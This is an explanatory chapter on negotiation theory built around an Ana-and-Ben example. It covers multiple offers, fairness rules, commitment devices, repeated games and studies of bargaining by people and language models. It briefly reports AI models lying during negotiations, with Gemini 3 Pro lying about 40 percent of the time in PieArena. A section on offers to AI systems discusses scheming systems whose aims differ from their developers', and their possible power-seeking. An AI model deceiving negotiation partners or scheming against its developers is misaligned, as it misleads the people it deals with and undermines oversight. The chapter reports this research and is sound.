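Ana could also offer Ben several packages at once and let him choose. If the packages are equally good for her, negotiation researchers call them multiple equivalent simultaneous offers. Leonardelli, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Multiple Equivalent Simultaneous Offers (MESOs) Reduce the Negotiator Dilemma*, compared them with a single package in six experiments.

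People who opened with a choice of packages got better results for themselves because the other side saw the choice as a more sincere attempt to reach agreement. The two sides also did better together because several packages were more likely than one to include a good starting point for the recipient. The people making the offers came across as more cooperative, too. None of these explanations requires the person making the offers to learn anything from the recipient's choice, so what Ana learns from Ben's choice is an additional benefit.

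*How to Use MESOs in Business Negotiations*, from Harvard Law School's Program on Negotiation, recommends giving each possible term a number of points and adding up the points in each package to make sure the packages are equal in value.

Packages that look equally good for the party offering them may not be. The Program on Negotiation's *The Value of Making Several Offers in Business Negotiations* describes a software company that offered clients three packages: its software for $1 million paid in 30 days, the same software for $1.5 million paid in 120 days, or an enhanced version for $1.35 million paid in 30 days. Clients responded well and the company's profits rose. But the first two packages are equally good for the company only if waiting another 90 days costs it a third of the $1.5 million. Unless it was very short of cash or doubted that clients would pay, it would gain a lot whenever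 a client chose to pay later.

To see what Ana can learn from a choice, suppose she will have the money for Ben's van in a year. If she pays today, she has to borrow at 25 percent. If she pays in two years, she can earn 5 percent on the money during the second year. The three packages below therefore cost her the same.

| Package | Cost to Ana, in money one year from now | Ben likes it best if his yearly discount factor is |
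| --- | --- | --- |
| $8,000 today | $10,000 | below 0.80 |
| $10,000 in one year | $10,000 | between 0.80 and 0.95 |
| $10,500 in two years | $10,000 | above 0.95 |

If Ben takes the $8,000, Ana can rule out factors above 0.80, as long as he chose carefully. If he might have made a mistake, she can only treat them as less likely. Suppose she started by considering factors of 0.70, 0.85 and 0.97 equally likely, and uses the noisy choice rule from earlier, with α equal to 1 for amounts in thousands of dollars. After his choice, their probabilities are 65, 28 and 7 percent.

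Ben may have chosen early payment because he doubts that Ana will pay him later. She shouldn't correct for that doubt here because, unlike in the project, she would be the one paying late. Pretending to be patient would leave Ben worse off if his choice is binding, since at a discount factor of 0.70, the $10,000 in a year is worth only $7,000 to him today.

The boundaries in the table depend on Ana's own costs. If she could borrow and save at 5 percent throughout, her equivalent packages would be $9,524 today, $10,000 in one year and $10,500 in two years. Both boundaries would be at about 0.95, and Ana would learn from Ben's choice only whether he was more or less patient than she was. That is enough for her to decide whether to pay early or late, but not to estimate his discount factor closely.

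### A safe offer or a tighter one

Once Ana knows what kind of package suits Ben, she still has to decide how much of the gain to keep. Suppose she is buying his five later units in the project and thinks his discount factor is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.60 and 0.90. She makes one final offer, and he accepts any price that leaves him better off.

| Price Ana offers | Chance that Ben accepts | Ana's gain if he accepts | Ana's average gain |
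| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.00 | 46% | 2.29 | 1.04 |
| 2.50 | 65% | 1.79 | 1.15 |
| 3.00 | 81% | 1.29 | 1.04 |
| 3.65 | 100% | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Ben would always accept a price of 3.65, but Ana gains more on average by offering 2.50, even though he refuses it about a third of the time. Each refusal loses a trade that could have benefited both, because Ben is less patient than Ana at every discount factor in her estimated range for him.

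To compare two prices, Ana divides her gain at the more generous price by her gain at the tighter one. For prices of 3.00 and 2.00, the ratio is 1.29/2.29, or 56 percent. The tighter offer is better for her only if Ben is more than 56 percent as likely to accept it as he is to accept the generous one.

A better estimate can remove the conflict between a safe offer and a profitable one. If Ana had narrowed Ben's factor to between 0.65 and 0.75, he would certainly accept 2.11, leaving her a gain of 2.18. Any lower price would bring her less on average.

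Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, built a program that multiplied its own gain from each trade it could propose by the probability that someone would accept, then proposed the trade with the highest result. After each response, it ruled out any preferences that didn't fit that response.

Qian and colleagues compared it with people and language models in a game with coloured chips. Each of three players started with ten chips of every colour. Green chips were worth 50 cents to everyone, while each player had private values between 10 cents and $1 for the other colours. The players made nine proposals in total. The researchers recruited 216 people, who earned real money, and then ran the same games with the programs and with two language models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. Every group contained players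 of only one kind.

The Bayesian programs achieved 74 to 80 percent of the largest possible total gain, although other players often refused their offers. People and GPT-4o achieved between 54 and 69 percent, and Gemini 1.5 Pro 42 to 45 percent. People tended to swap equal numbers of chips, while GPT-4o often offered more chips than it asked for. Other copies of GPT-4o usually accepted these offers, but the early deals often left players without the chips they needed for better deals later.

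The Bayesian programs assumed that the others would accept any trade that left them better off. This gave them an important advantage, because it was always true in a group of identical programs. But if Ben refused 2.00 because he found it insulting, the same program would infer that his discount factor was above 0.74, and it would offer too much next time or miss the trade.

### Knowing what the other side wants and using it

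The best package also depends on getting something back for each concession. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, tested whether language models do this when they know the other side's preferences. Two copies of the same model, one as buyer and one as seller, had to settle ten terms of a car sale, including price, delivery, colour and warranty. The researchers drew new preferences for each negotiation, and in some they gave one or both sides a ranked summary of what the other wanted.

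The informed models also received clear advice on how to use the summary, such as never giving away something the other side valued without getting something in return. The researchers ran 100 negotiations per condition with Alibaba's Qwen3-235B and repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-R1. The table compares negotiations where only the seller received the summary with those where neither side did. Utility is 0 at a party's walk-away point and 1 at its ideal deal.

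| Model | Change in seller's utility | Change in buyer's utility | Negotiations that failed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.044 | +0.069 | rose from 13% to 22% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.016 | +0.070 | fell from 11% to 10% |

Giving the seller extra information helped the buyer. With Qwen3, the buyer's gain is more than three times its standard error, but the seller's loss is less than twice its standard error and could be due to chance. The spread of the results also implies that the averages include only completed deals. If each failure counts as zero, the Qwen3 buyer's average is about 0.56 whether or not the seller is informed, while the seller's falls from 0.39 to 0.31. DeepSeek-R1's buyers still do better with failures counted this way. By either measure, the study gives no sign that the sellers profited from the extra information.

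The sellers did understand the information. According to Cosentino and colleagues, the informed models' written reasoning identified the other side's priorities early and mostly correctly. The sellers then tended to give the buyers what they wanted. When the two sides wanted different car models, interiors, warranties or service packages, the buyers got their choice in 63 to 91 percent of cases. Sellers who gave way on the car model or interior got almost the same price as those who didn't. The final price depended much more on the first price mentioned than on how much either side cared about price.

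The instructions may have contributed to this, because they told both sides that making a deal was important and that they should seriously consider reasonable offers. Informing both Qwen3 models also raised their combined utility from 1.096 to 1.148.

Cosentino and colleagues then required both models to write a plan before each offer, naming something to give, something to ask for in return and the resulting package. Agreements between informed models became no more efficient, and with Qwen3 the share of failed negotiations rose from 13 to 20 percent. In one case, the buyer offered a 15 percent down payment if the seller would pay $7,000 for the buyer's old car. The seller replied by offering free accessories but wanted to pay only $5,000 for it. Each plan made sense, but the seller's dropped the trade the buyer had just proposed.

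A third study, *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), found much better results. MBA students negotiated with OpenAI's GPT-5 at the end of a negotiation course. In a sale where only the price was open, GPT-5 captured 60 percent of the surplus across 68 completed deals. In a job negotiation with seven issues, the students captured 54 percent across 40 completed deals. That was not significantly different from an even split, even though they had just been coached on this type of case.

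The researchers also had pairs of students, and pairs of copies of the same model, negotiate another job offer, and measured how much of the possible surplus each pair created. On a normalised scale, the students averaged 0.87, GPT-5 averaged 0.96 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 0.80. The researchers then gave the models a planning aid that tracked what the other side seemed to want and set goals for each round. With it, Claude Opus 4.5 rose to 0.90, GPT-5 hardly improved, and no model did significantly worse than the students any more.

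GPT-5 may be a better negotiator than the models in the car sales. The planning aid also covered more than a single exchange, which could be why it helped when Cosentino and colleagues' template didn't. But the cases and instructions differed too, and in narrowing a list of 326 models to 13, Zhu and colleagues had removed models that couldn't reliably complete a negotiation or walk away when no deal was possible.

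PieArena tested the newest models in the three studies, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, but the only model that negotiated with the students was GPT-5. Qian and colleagues also tried Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini, which were newer than their main models, but neither could reliably propose a valid trade. AI companies have released stronger models since these studies, so Ana should test a current model on a practice case before letting it negotiate for her. A model may describe Ben's priorities perfectly and still concede everything, so she should check whether it gets something in return for its concessions.

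She should also be careful when the other party is an AI model. In PieArena's negotiations between models, Gemini 3 Pro had a lie rate of about 40 percent and xAI's Grok 4 about 11 percent. Several models lied much more when they were negotiating only over price, and their claims in those negotiations are often hard to check.

### When the two sides disagree about what is fair

Ana's best price of 2.50 is based on the assumption that Ben will accept any offer that leaves him better off. If she knows that he will, she can keep almost all of the surplus. He may do better if she expects him to refuse unfair offers. But if he refuses every offer he considers even slightly unfair, they will both lose the trade when they honestly disagree about what is fair.

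In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, Yudkowsky proposes that a party can accept a deal it considers unfair, but only if the other side gets less than it would have got from a fair one. In his example, two players get 12 each if they cooperate fully and 8 each if they don't cooperate at all. The first player considers 12 each fair and should refuse a deal that gives it 9 and the other player 14. But suppose the second player sincerely believes that 11 for the first and 13 for itself is fair. The first player can then accept 10 for itself and 11 for the other. Both do better than with no cooperation, and the second player gains nothing by insisting on its own idea of fairness, because it could have had 12.

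When one side makes a single final offer, the other can apply the same principle by accepting an offer less often the more unfair it is. Suppose Ben considers an even split of the surplus fair, which means a price of 3.00 for his later units. He works out how often he can accept a lower price without making it more profitable for Ana, on average, than offering 3.00.

| Price Ana offers | Ana's gain if he accepts | How often Ben accepts | Ana's average gain |
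| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3.00 | 1.29 | always | 1.29 |
| 2.50 | 1.79 | just under 72% | just under 1.29 |
| 2.00 | 2.29 | just under 56% | just under 1.29 |

If Ana knows this, she has no reason to offer less than 3.00. If she thinks 2.50 is fair, they will still trade most of the time.

To split the gains evenly, Ben needs to know how much Ana gains, and she can lie about it. His later units are worth 4.29 to her. If she convinces him that they are worth only 3.00, an even split appears to require a price of 2.36, which he accepts every time. She then gains 1.93 instead of 1.29, and he gains only 0.64. Other ways of dividing a surplus based on what people say they want have the same weakness, as when Ben understated how much he preferred the van to the workshop.

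Ben can partly protect himself by using his own estimate of Ana's gain instead of her claim. If he estimates that the units are worth 4.00 to her, he will consider 2.86 fair and accept 2.36 only about 70 percent of the time. Ana then averages 1.34 from offering 2.36 but gets 1.43 from offering 2.86, so she no longer gains by making the lower offer.

Overestimating her gain can be worse for him. If he thinks the units are worth 5.00 to her, he will consider 3.36 fair, and she would gain only 0.93 at that price. She does better by offering barely more than 1.72, the lowest price he can accept without a loss. He accepts that offer about half the time, so she gains 1.29 on average and he gains almost nothing.

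The rule also requires Ben's refusals to be final. If Ana can make the same offer of 2.00 again the next day, her chance of getting it accepted at least once rises from 56 to 81 percent. Yudkowsky adds that the other party's alternatives matter. A buyer who accepts a smaller quantity at an unfairly low price loses nothing if a second seller will supply the rest at the same price. If Ana has never heard of the rule, Ben's refusals won't influence her offer, and he loses some trades that would have helped him.

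In a comment on the post, one reader suggested a more generous alternative, in which each player gets the share that the other considers fair for it. In Yudkowsky's example, the first player would get 11 and the second 12, which is better for both than 10 and 11. But each player's idea of fairness would then affect only what the other gets, so a player who wanted to hurt or threaten the other could name a very low share for it without reducing its own payoff.

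The principle also assumes that each party already has some idea of a fair deal. Ana and Ben can split their surplus evenly because they measure it in present units, but Yudkowsky leaves open how to define a fair deal when the parties' utilities have no common unit.

### Improving a deal after signing it

Ana and Ben may reach an agreement that neither finds unfair but that wastes possible gains. If they settle the van sale by meeting halfway on both price and payment date, the deal is worth 0.50 to each of them. If Ben instead gave way completely on price in return for immediate payment, the deal would be worth 0.70 to each.

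Howard Raiffa's *Post-settlement settlements* (1985), as Weiss describes it in *Congratulations, You Reached Agreement. Now Can You Make It Better?*, proposes that parties who have reached an agreement ask each other whether they can improve it before carrying it out. If the signed agreement stands unless both prefer a new one, it becomes each party's reservation value in the second negotiation, and neither can end up worse off.

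Ben can now be more open about needing the money early, because Ana can't use it to take back what he has already secured. The Program on Negotiation's *MESO* (2010), adapted from an article by Max Bazerman, also suggests that people may feel more relaxed once they know they can reach agreement.

They can still disagree about how to divide the additional gain. Ana could offer a payment date that scores 0.75 for Ben in return for her ideal price. That would raise her utility from 0.50 to 0.775 and his only to 0.525. If both expect from the start that there will be a second round, they may also bargain harder over the first agreement, because it determines what each gets if the second round fails.

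Once Ana and Ben have signed a deal, Ana can experiment more safely. She can offer him three new packages, each slightly better for her than that deal. If he prefers one of them, they both gain and she learns something about his priorities. If he rejects all three, she still has the original deal.

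## Making agreements that last when preferences change

Ana gains from a signed deal only if Ben carries out his part. In the project trade, she gives him 3 units today in return for 5 in three years. That is worthwhile for her only if he is at least about 70 percent likely to deliver.

### The impatient party gets its share first

Any trade between parties with different time horizons carries this risk, because the patient party has to deliver first, which leaves the party that cares less about the future still owing its side of the deal.

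When Ben signed, he valued the 5 units he would give up in three years at 1.72 units. When the date arrives, he values them at the full 5, and he has already spent the 3 units Ana gave him. He may have intended to honor the agreement, but he now does better by keeping the units unless he would lose something by breaking it.

Suppose that if Ben defaults, people who hear about it offer him worse terms, so he loses the same amount every year, starting one year after the default. The table shows how large that yearly loss has to be to outweigh the 5 units.

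| Ben's yearly discount factor | Yearly loss that outweighs keeping 5 units |
| --- | --- |
| 0.95 | 0.26 |
| 0.85 | 0.88 |
| 0.70 | 2.14 |
| 0.50 | 5.00 |

A bad reputation would deter someone as patient as Ana if it meant a loss of 0.26 a year, but the loss would have to be eight times as large to deter Ben.

Ana could also threaten never to trade with him again, but this may not worry him. If they made the same trade every year, from the third year on Ben would receive 3 new units and owe 5 old ones, so ending the arrangement would save him 2 units a year. The threat works only if Ben gets something else from dealing with her.

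The reason Ben acts impatient matters here, although it did not affect the price. If he is patient but has a 30 percent chance each year of being gone, there is only a 34 percent chance that he will be there to deliver in three years. That is far below the 70 percent Ana needs, even if he is honest.

### A promise that looks worse the next day

A party can also sign in good faith and then change its mind because of present bias. Greta gives everything later than today 0.6 of its full weight and doesn't discount in any other way. On Monday she agrees to pay Ana 10 units on Tuesday in return for 15 on Wednesday. On Monday the deal is worth

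0.6 × (15 − 10) = 3

to her. On Tuesday the payment is immediate and only the reward is still in the future, so going ahead is worth

0.6 × 15 − 10 = −1,

and she refuses. She has learned nothing new since Monday, and by Wednesday she would be glad to have paid.

An immediate penalty of more than 1 unit would hold Greta to the deal. If the penalty falls due a day later, it has to be more than 1.67, because she also gives a delayed penalty only 0.6 of its weight. A penalty slightly too small, such as 0.9, does the most harm, because she pays it to get out and ends up worse off than if she had never signed. A very large penalty would keep her in the deal even if she had an emergency on Monday night and badly needed the 10 units.

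Whether Greta wants the penalty depends on whether she foresees Tuesday's change of mind, as with the people deciding whether to join a gym.

| | No penalty | Immediate penalty of 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Naive Greta, who expects to pay | Signs, then refuses | Signs and pays |
| Sophisticated Greta, who expects to refuse | Sees no point in signing | Signs and pays |

On Monday, a sophisticated Greta would give as much as 3 units to have the penalty added, because without it she gets nothing from the deal. A naive Greta would give nothing for it, but she has no reason to object, since she doesn't expect to pay it. If a counterpart resists a modest penalty, Ana should ask why. They may be planning to default, or they may honestly doubt that they will have the money.

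### Whether people want to be held to their plans

Many people accept a commitment when it costs nothing. *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (Ashraf, Karlan and Yin, 2006) studied a bank in the Philippines that offered some customers an account they couldn't draw on until they reached a date or savings goal they had chosen. Of those offered the account, 28 percent opened one. After a year, savings had grown by 81 percentage points more in the group offered the account than in a comparison group. Women whose earlier survey answers suggested present bias were more likely to open one.

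Demand for commitment is weaker when it can cost people money. Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010), in *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, offered smokers an account that would return their deposits after six months if they passed a nicotine test and give the money to charity if they failed. Only 11 percent signed up. Smokers who got the offer were 3 percentage points more likely to pass the test than those who didn't. In the experiment by Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger on scheduling tedious work, about 60 percent of participants chose to bind themselves to their earlier plans when this was free, but few would pay even 25 cents for it.

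People who turn down a commitment may be naive, or they may value being able to change their plans. Either way, Ana would probably do better to include a modest penalty in the standard terms than to wait for counterparts to ask for one.

### Trades that run for many years

Greta's deal is over in three days, but Ana and Ben might deal with each other for much longer, in which case their agreement has to suit both of them at every date. Suppose they run a business that earns 10 units a year as long as both take part. Either can leave at the start of any year and earn 2 units a year alone. Their discount factors are still 0.95 and 0.70. Each figure in the table is the constant yearly income that the person would value as much as the plan.

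| Plan | Ben | Ana |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Split the income equally every year | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Ben takes everything for two years, then Ana takes everything | 5.1 | 9.0 |
| Ben takes everything for two years, then gets 2 a year | 6.1 | 7.2 |

If Ana and Ben were equally patient, the two figures would add up to 10 under any plan, because each year would carry the same weight for Ana as for Ben. Because their patience differs, the figures add up to 14.1 under the second plan. Lehrer and Pauzner showed that players with different discount factors can make gains like this by trading payoffs across time.

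But the second plan fails in its third year, because from then on Ben gets nothing and can earn 2 a year by leaving. If Ana foresees this, she won't give up her income in the first two years. Greater patience wouldn't solve the problem, since Ben prefers 2 a year to nothing whatever his discount factor. A plan like this can therefore fail even if it gives both players more overall than they could get alone. Equally patient partners avoid this problem because they can reach any division that gives each of them more than 2 by splitting every year's income in that proportion.

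The third plan lasts because Ben never does better by leaving. Sugaya (2015), in *Characterizing the limit set of perfect and public equilibrium payoffs with unequal discounting*, states the general condition. For each player and every date t,

(1 − δ)(gₜ + δgₜ₊₁ + δ²gₜ₊₂ + …) ≥ m,

where δ is the player's discount factor, g is what the player gets in each period, and m is the least that the others can hold the player to. In the example m is 2. Meeting the condition leaves Ana with 7.2 instead of 9.0, though Ben also gets about 1 more.

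Lehrer and Pauzner considered only two players and assumed that they could coordinate using a random signal that both see, such as a public coin toss. *Repeated Games Without Public Randomization* (Dasgupta and Ghosh, 2019) removed both restrictions. It also showed that if nobody can leave and the discount factors are suitable, all the players can get close to the best that each could get individually in a single round. For example, if Ben's discount factor were 0.1 and Ana's 0.99, giving Ben the first year's income and Ana all the rest would be worth 9.0 to him and 9.9 to her.

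Dasgupta and Ghosh also worked out strategies that keep such plans going. Each plan has an opening phase of limited length, followed by a phase that continues forever. If a player breaks the agreement during the opening phase, the others punish that player and then resume the plan where it stopped. In the later phase, they receive their reward for carrying out the punishment. Ana therefore can't avoid one of her two years without income by breaking the agreement, because the plan will resume with that year after she is punished.

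The players also have to be able to tell who broke the agreement. Sugaya studied games in which players see only an imperfect signal of what the others did, such as the business's profits. The plans can still hold if the signals show statistically which of two players is more likely to have cheated, because the players can then shift future income from that player to the other. If a bad year looks the same whether Ana or Ben was slacking, the players can't do this.

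In the experiment by Agranov and colleagues, players almost always kept such trades across time, but the game made them easy to keep. An impatient player who refused to give way in the later rounds would have earned 0 points instead of 1. No pair with discount factors of 0.9 and 0.3 broke such an agreement. In 14 pairs where both players were impatient, the players agreed to take turns and one of them broke the agreement within two rounds. In 11 of these pairs, the other player responded in the next round by insisting on their own preferred outcome. The experiment doesn't show what Ben would do if he could keep 5 units by breaking his word.

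### When neither side knows how patient the other is

If neither Ana nor Ben knows the other's discount factor, each also has to judge whether the other will find cooperation worthwhile. Maor and Solan studied this problem in *Cooperation under Incomplete Information on the Discount Factors* (2014), using a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 4 and the other gets 0. A cooperative player starts by cooperating and defects forever once the other has defected.

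Cooperating in the first round costs a player 1 unit, whatever the other does. If the other is cooperative, it brings 2 more units in every later round. A player with discount factor δ who thinks the other is cooperative with probability p should therefore cooperate if

p × 2δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 1.

If the player is sure of the other, this requires a discount factor of at least 1/3. With less certainty, it requires more patience.

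| Discount factor | How likely the other must be to cooperate |
| --- | --- |
| 0.40 | 75% |
| 0.50 | 50% |
| 0.70 | 21% |
| 0.95 | 3% |

Ana would risk cooperating on very little evidence, while a much less patient counterpart would need a lot of reassurance. Maor and Solan point out that doubts can also build on each other. Ben may be patient enough to cooperate and believe that Ana is too, but still defect because he thinks she wrongly expects him to defect. Ana can reduce this risk by promising to cooperate and telling Ben that she expects him to do the same.

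Present bias raises the threshold. Chade, Prokopovych and Smith (2008) analysed games between players who give extra weight to the current round in *Repeated games with present-biased preferences*. In the game above, a player like Greta, who gives later rounds 0.6 of their usual weight, needs a discount factor of at least 0.45 even if she is certain that the other player will cooperate.

### Securing the later delivery

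If reputation and future business aren't enough to make Ben deliver, Ana can change the terms, most obviously by holding back part of his payment until he does. Ben values a unit in three years at 0.51 less than Ana does, so each unit she moves from today to the delivery date reduces the gain from the trade by 0.51. If Ben has no other reason to deliver, she has to hold back 5 units, which eliminates the entire gain of 2.57.

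Ana could start with smaller trades instead. If she gives 0.3 units now for 0.5 later, she risks only a tenth as much. Maor and Solan mention models by Watson and by Blonsky and Probst in which players build trust gradually. But Ben may deliver the 0.5 units only because he expects Ana to offer him 3 next, so a good record on small trades is weak evidence about a large one. Testing him also takes time, though less if the trade lasts a month rather than three years.

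Collateral can protect Ana even if Ben defaults. Suppose he pledges his van, which she could sell in three years for 3 units. The deal then pays off for her if he is at least 25 percent likely to deliver, rather than 70 percent without the van. If the van would sell for 3.5 units or more, she can't lose. To make Ben want to deliver, the van has to be worth more than 5 units to him at that point, but it needn't be worth that much to anyone else. A van fitted out for his work is therefore better security than an ordinary van with the same resale price. However, if Ben owns something that sells easily, he may be able to borrow against it elsewhere and not need Ana.

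A third party can also help. Ana should ask Ben to sign over his claim on the project today, so that the project pays her directly in three years. He then gets his 3 units at once and has nothing left to deliver, so it no longer matters whether he becomes impatient or moves away. She still bears the risk that the project won't pay. Ordinary escrow would suit this trade less well, because a custodian would keep Ana's money until Ben delivered, which is the same as holding back the whole payment.

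Having a custodian hold the later goods is the best remedy when Ben already has a claim to them that he can transfer. If he has promised to spend ten weekends repairing Ana's roof three years from now, no custodian can hold that work for her, so she has to rely on collateral, a penalty or his reputation.

### Offers to AI systems

Some researchers have proposed deals with AI systems whose aims differ from their developers'. *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* describes a deal in which a system would be safe and useful for a fixed term, such as 2026 to 2028, and people would pay it later if it had kept to the terms. The system would have to deliver first and trust people to pay. Researchers disagree about what such systems want, if anything. Alexa Pan of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, says in Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* that a system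 only has to act as if it can make deals. In one experiment Transformer describes, Claude 3 Opus, an older Anthropic model, could object to tasks and direct up to $4,000 to causes it chose. It accepted more than 75 percent of the time, but the money changed its behaviour no more than the chance to take its objections to Anthropic staff did. A system might want something now or resources in the distant future. It is also unclear whether a promise made in one conversation would bind other copies of the same model.

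There may also be no deal that both sides would accept. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* is hopeful about deals with systems too weak to have a good chance of seizing power, but argues that people would have to offer better terms to make up for any doubt about payment. The law professor Peter Salib told Transformer that a system that admits it has different aims invites its developers to modify it or keep it out of use, so even a deal that goes roughly to plan could leave it worse off. He favours giving AI systems the right to own property and make contracts. Pan thinks such rights would make deals easier to enforce but aren't strictly necessary. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026) suggests that companies commit to rules about honesty so that a system can trust a genuine offer. Immediate payment would remove the need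 for a long-term promise, but it would only suit a system that wants something it can use straight away.

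## How much trade is lost because preferences stay private

Collateral and reputation can hold Ben to a deal he has signed, but he and Ana may never sign one. Each may hold out for a better price than the other can accept, and they may walk away from a trade that would have helped both. Some of these losses are unavoidable when neither side can see the other's preferences.

### Why no procedure secures every beneficial trade

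Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, studied a seller who owns one object and a buyer who might pay money for it. Their theorem has five conditions:

- Each party knows what the object is worth to itself. The other party knows only a range, any value in the range is possible, and neither party's value gives information about the other's.
- The two ranges overlap, so there may or may not be anything to gain.
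- Either party can stay out if it expects to lose.
- Nobody outside the deal adds money to it.
- Both parties are indifferent to risk, and money is worth the same to them with or without the object.

Under these conditions, no procedure, whether haggling, sealed offers, mediation or anything else, always leaves the object with the party who values it more. To prove this, Myerson and Satterthwaite only had to study procedures in which honest reports serve both parties best, because any other procedure can be turned into one of these. A mediator could ask both parties for their values in confidence and then make the moves each would have made. If a party could gain by lying to the mediator, it could also have gained by changing its own moves in the original procedure, so those moves weren't its best.

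Such procedures cost money. The simplest way to keep a buyer honest is to let his report decide whether he gets the object but not what he pays. For example, he could pay the value the seller reports, while she receives the value he reports. If the object is worth 3 to her and 5 to him, he pays 3, she receives 5, and someone else has to supply the other 2, which is the entire surplus. An entry fee might cover the gap, but a buyer with a low value has little chance of trading and won't pay one. When the buyer's and seller's possible values span the same range, Myerson and Satterthwaite's formula gives a minimum average subsidy equal to the whole average surplus.

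The conditions fail in some simple cases. If the seller's value lies between 0 and 4 and the buyer's between 5 and 9, both always gain from trading at 4.50. In one of Myerson and Satterthwaite's examples, the seller's value is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's is either 0 or 3. A fixed price of 2 then allows every beneficial trade, but it no longer does if each value in between has even a small chance of occurring.

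### Two sealed offers

*Bargaining under Incomplete Information* (Chatterjee and Samuelson, 1983) analyses the procedure Ana and Ben used with their envelopes, in which the buyer and seller trade at the midpoint of their two prices if the buyer's is at least as high as the seller's. In the paper, though, neither party knows what the object is worth to the other.

Suppose each party's value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. In one equilibrium,

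seller's price = ⅔ × seller's value + 1/4

buyer's price = ⅔ × buyer's value + 1/12.

A seller with a value of 0.30 asks for 0.45. If she asked for 0.01 more, she would get an extra 0.005 in the 45 percent of cases where the buyer's price is high enough. But she would lose a sale worth about 0.15 to her in 1.5 percent of cases, which cancels the benefit. The buyer offers less than his value for similar reasons.

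The seller's price is low enough for a trade only if the buyer's value exceeds hers by at least 1/4, which happens in 9/32 of cases. Both could gain from trading in half of all cases. The average surplus is 9/64, or 84 percent of the possible 1/6. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no other procedure gives a higher average surplus with these values.

| Procedure | Pairs that trade | Share of possible surplus |
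| --- | --- | --- |
| Every beneficial trade happens | 50% | 100% |
| Sealed offers, in the equilibrium above | 28% | 84% |
| Fixed price of 0.50 | 25% | 75% |
| Seller names a final price | 25% | 75% |

With sealed offers, the parties miss 44 percent of the beneficial trades but lose only 16 percent of the surplus, because the trades they miss are the least valuable. The missed trades would have gained an average of 0.12, compared with 0.50 for the trades they make.

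The equilibrium also requires each party to know how much the other shades its price, and parties can't always learn to predict each other. If both shade their prices more than they would in equilibrium, they will lose more trades.

### People who talk first

In *How Communication Improves Efficiency in Bargaining Games*, Valley, Thompson and colleagues (2002) let players communicate before the sealed-offer game. Players gained more from trade than any equilibrium allows, especially when they talked face to face, because they settled on a single price that reflected both values. Suppose the object is worth 0.50 to the seller and 0.70 to the buyer. Under the equilibrium formulas, the seller asks for 0.58 and the buyer offers 0.55, so they don't trade. If they tell each other their values, they can both write 0.60.

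McGinn, Thompson and Bazerman compared pairs who talked face to face, pairs who exchanged written messages and pairs who didn't communicate (*Dyadic processes of disclosure and reciprocity in bargaining with communication*). Communication again helped people do better than economic theory predicts, which the researchers attribute to disclosure and reciprocity.

Such openness is risky. If the seller claimed a value of 0.64 and the buyer believed her, they would both write 0.67, and she would gain 0.17 instead of 0.10. The theorem assumes that people lie whenever lying benefits them, and many evidently don't. Saran, in *How Communication Improves Efficiency in Bargaining*, reconciles the experiments with the theory by adding a small proportion of players who always tell the truth.

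Communication also helps in a real market. On 23 May 2016, eBay's German site started letting buyers and sellers attach messages to their price offers on the desktop site, but not in the mobile app. In *Communication and Bargaining Breakdown*, Backus, Blake and colleagues (2023) compared how outcomes changed on the two versions. Among people who used messages because they had become available, the rate of breakdown fell by 14 percent.

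The effect grew over four weeks and then levelled off. Backus and colleagues conclude from the text of the messages that regular users were learning how to write them. Their study measures how often negotiations failed, not how often a failed negotiation could have benefited both sides. To find that out, researchers have to estimate what buyers and sellers were willing to accept.

### Haggling over used cars

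In *The Efficiency of Real-World Bargaining*, Larsen (2020) estimated how much trade is lost to private preferences in American wholesale used-car auctions, where dealers buy from other dealers and from companies such as banks and rental firms. The seller sets a secret minimum price. If the bidding stops below it, the highest bidder can negotiate with the seller, usually by phone through the auction house. Larsen had records of about 265,000 attempted sales between 2007 and 2010, including offers in negotiations that failed.

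A researcher can infer buyers' values from car auctions. Bidding stops when the second-highest bidder drops out, so the final bid shows roughly what the car is worth to that bidder. With enough auctions and an estimate of how many people bid in each, the researcher can work out how values vary among buyers.

Larsen inferred how much sellers valued their cars from their responses to the auction price. A seller who accepts the price presumably values the car at no more than that, and one who walks away values it at no less. Because a seller who makes a counter-offer could be in either position, Larsen obtained a range instead of a single estimate. For example, he estimated that between 56 and 80 percent of dealers valued their car at least $1,000 below what its characteristics would suggest.

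About 35 percent of negotiations over dealers' cars failed. In 49 to 64 percent of these failures, the buyer valued the car more than the seller did. Missed trades cost an average of $422 to $1,139 per negotiation, or 17 to 23 percent of the possible surplus.

Almost all of this loss was avoidable. Larsen calculated that the best possible procedure with private values would fall only $9 to $59 short of the full surplus. The shortfall is small because most sellers valued their cars well below what buyers would pay, so the two ranges overlapped little. The missed trades were worth an average of roughly $2,500 to $5,100 each (the loss divided by the number of missed trades), not much below the average for all beneficial trades.

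Larsen estimates these ranges without a complete theory of how dealers bargain, but he assumes that dealers' values are independent once he allows for differences between cars that both sides can see. He also can't tell whether the loss comes from alternating offers or from the way these dealers use them. The ideal procedure might be too complicated to run, since its designer has to know how both sides' values are distributed.

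### Offers on eBay

Freyberger and Larsen (2024), in *How Well Does Bargaining Work in Consumer Markets*, studied 12,012 negotiations over 36 products on eBay's American site. The seller posted a price, a buyer made a lower offer, and each side could make up to three offers. Many had little bargaining experience, so the researchers tried to assume as little as possible about their strategies.

The researchers first assumed only that nobody proposes or accepts a price that would leave them worse off, or walks away from one that would leave them better off. They could learn almost nothing about missed trades from this assumption, because in every failed negotiation the buyer may or may not have valued the product more than the seller did.

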